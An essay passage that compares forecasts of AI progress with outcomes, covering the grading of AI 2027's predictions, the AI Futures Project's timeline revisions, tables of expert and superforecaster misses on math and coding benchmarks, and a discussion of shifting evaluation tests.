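*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The team has since graded its predictions repeatedly. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Progress on time horizons was on schedule by the team's original model but ran at only 66% of the pace in its published chart, which contained an error. An outside count, the *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track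 after a year, and 4 as behind.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%. Part of the rise may come from the grading, because the team dropped its older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts that had gone badly. It also marked wrong the prediction that China would have merged its leading AI projects by then.

Lifland and colleagues then inferred from METR's uncertain estimate of Anthropic's speed-up that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, their estimates of AI's help with research had been well behind it. They all now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers at some point in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had recently put the chance of that happening before 2029 at only 50%.

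The AI Futures Project's forecasts got later during 2025 and then earlier again, and the team has been accused of moving its dates. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Changing a forecast when evidence arrives is reasonable as long as the old one stays on record, and the team's old forecasts do.

A note that Kokotajlo and colleagues added in November 2025 is closer to a reinterpretation. They explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, but that their medians were later. For example, if someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next eight years 10%, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is 2030. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so the difference probably arose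 as they worked. Still, many readers thought the authors expected AGI by 2027, and a prominent note at publication would have prevented that.

### Experts and superforecasters

Most experts and superforecasters expected slower progress on mathematics and benchmarks than models have made.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd, August 2025: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
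| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Median expert, spring 2026: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher, December 2024: about 2054 | November 2026 at the latest |
| AI helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem | Median expert, 2025: 60% by 2040 | November 2026 at the latest |

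Todd's two forecasts were more optimistic than most of the panel's. The time-horizon forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and a model nearly reached it while the survey was still open. The 60% comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a $1 million reward. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027.

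The wording of a question can decide whether an event settles it. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Its median forecast was December 2035. The Riemann proof settles the question about help, but probably not this one, because of Alpöge's guidance.

Todd finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, because what they predicted for six months ahead usually took 6 to 18 months. But AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one of five settled forecasts as correct, the one about the Olympiad gold medal. It marks any forecast that missed its date as wrong and deliberately chooses the loudest predictions, so it isn't a fair sample of what leaders said.

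The superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress, but across all 38 questions settled so far from the 2022 tournament, they and the experts were about equally accurate. This was partly because the experts were even more overoptimistic about green technology. Extending current trends was at least as accurate as the typical individual in either group. Accuracy on these short-term questions was unrelated to people's views about long-term risks, so the record gives little reason to prefer either group's date for AGI. In spring 2026, assuming that AGI arrives this century, the median expert predicted 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

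These misses are strong evidence against forecasts of slow progress on checkable tasks. They are weaker evidence for the claim that scale is enough, because the forecasters were mostly asked when something would happen, and it happened early partly because of new methods.

### Changing the test afterwards

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people respond to each new result by saying that nobody ever doubted it, then name some other achievement that would convince them. Aaronson says that twenty years ago even the most sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. People can reasonably decide that an old test was a bad one, as many did with chess, but they should also admit that they expected a different result.

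Forecasters can make such changes harder by attaching probabilities to precise tasks. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores predictions in five categories, including mathematics and playing video games. Each category has an easier task, given an 80% chance of success by the end of the year, and a harder one, given a 20% chance. If these probabilities are well calibrated, about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones should succeed. If a sceptic also gave probabilities for the ten tasks, each result would show which forecaster had given the actual outcome a higher probability.
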